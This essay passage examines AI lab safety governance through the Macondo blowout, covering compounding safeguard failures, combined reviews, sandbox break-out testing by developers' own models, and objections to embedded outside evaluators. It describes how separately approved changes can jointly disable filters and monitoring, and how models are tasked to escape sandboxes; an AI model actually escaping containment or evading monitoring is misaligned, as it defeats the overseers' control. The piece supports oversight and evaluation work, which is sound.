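BP changed its plan for the Macondo well repeatedly in the last week before the blowout, and no one assessed the combined effect of the changes. This was dangerous because increases in the risk of layered safeguards failing can multiply. Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards that fail independently, and in the week before a run three teams each make a change that doubles the failure probability of one safeguard. Together, the changes make a joint failure eight times as likely. But each team can truthfully report that its own change doubles the risk, and a busy manager might accept all three changes because the risk was very small to begin with.

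Separate reviews can miss even more when one change affects two safeguards. One reviewer might approve turning off the hacking filters for a test, which is acceptable if the containment and monitoring are sound, while another approves excluding the test from monitoring, which might be acceptable if the filters are on. Somebody has to know about both decisions, because each relies on a safeguard that the other removes.

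OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that could make safeguards less dependent on one another. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. Under the safety case guidelines, staff should be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. The value of this process depends on whether small changes between stages also reopen the review, as they did not at BP.

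A combined review should also look for cascades. OpenAI now runs its models in a restricted sandbox, inside a virtual machine that separates them from the underlying computer, on a network with no route to the internet. It has its strongest models try to break out. Some of those attempts should start with the sandbox already broken, because an attack that fails at the sandbox doesn't test the layers outside it.

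### The case against outside checks

The simplest objection to outside checks is their cost. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Developers also lose staff time and possibly their lead over rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators. These burdens seem small next to a failure on the scale of Macondo, and they are a better argument for public funding or a levy on all developers than for having no outside checks.

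The companies worry more about leaks. An evaluator may work for several competitors, and what it learns at one could be very valuable to another. METR has reported two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. To limit the risk of leaks, METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This separation also makes it harder for METR to notice that two companies have the same flaw.

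A third objection is that outsiders know too little. Barkett and colleagues accept that the expertise needed to evaluate AI systems builds up where people develop them, and that the gap widens every year. The obvious reply is to give outside evaluators the access an employee has, but that could make them less independent. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and years of good relations had replaced independent verification. Evaluators who share an office with the developers for long enough may come to share their assumptions, as the BP and Transocean men did within an hour in one cabin. Rotating the evaluators would help, but some of the knowledge they had gained would be lost.

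False reassurance is the objection that applies most directly to Macondo, where a test that seemed successful made people less watchful. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the material.

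An evaluator who sees only part of a developer's work can increase the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training run in ten has a dangerous flaw, and that the last safeguard fails to contain it one time in ten. Without an evaluator, one run in 100 ends badly. An evaluator who can examine 30 percent of the work, and catches every flaw in it, cuts this to 0.7 runs in 100. But if staff relax after a clean report, so that the last safeguard fails one time in five, 1.4 runs in 100 end badly, which is more than with no evaluator.

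The remedy is to give a clean report no more weight than it deserves. Krell still preferred having METR's team to not having it, but wanted Anthropic to treat the arrangement as a pilot and add evaluators as its models improve. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims, which makes it clearer what a favourable result covers. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.
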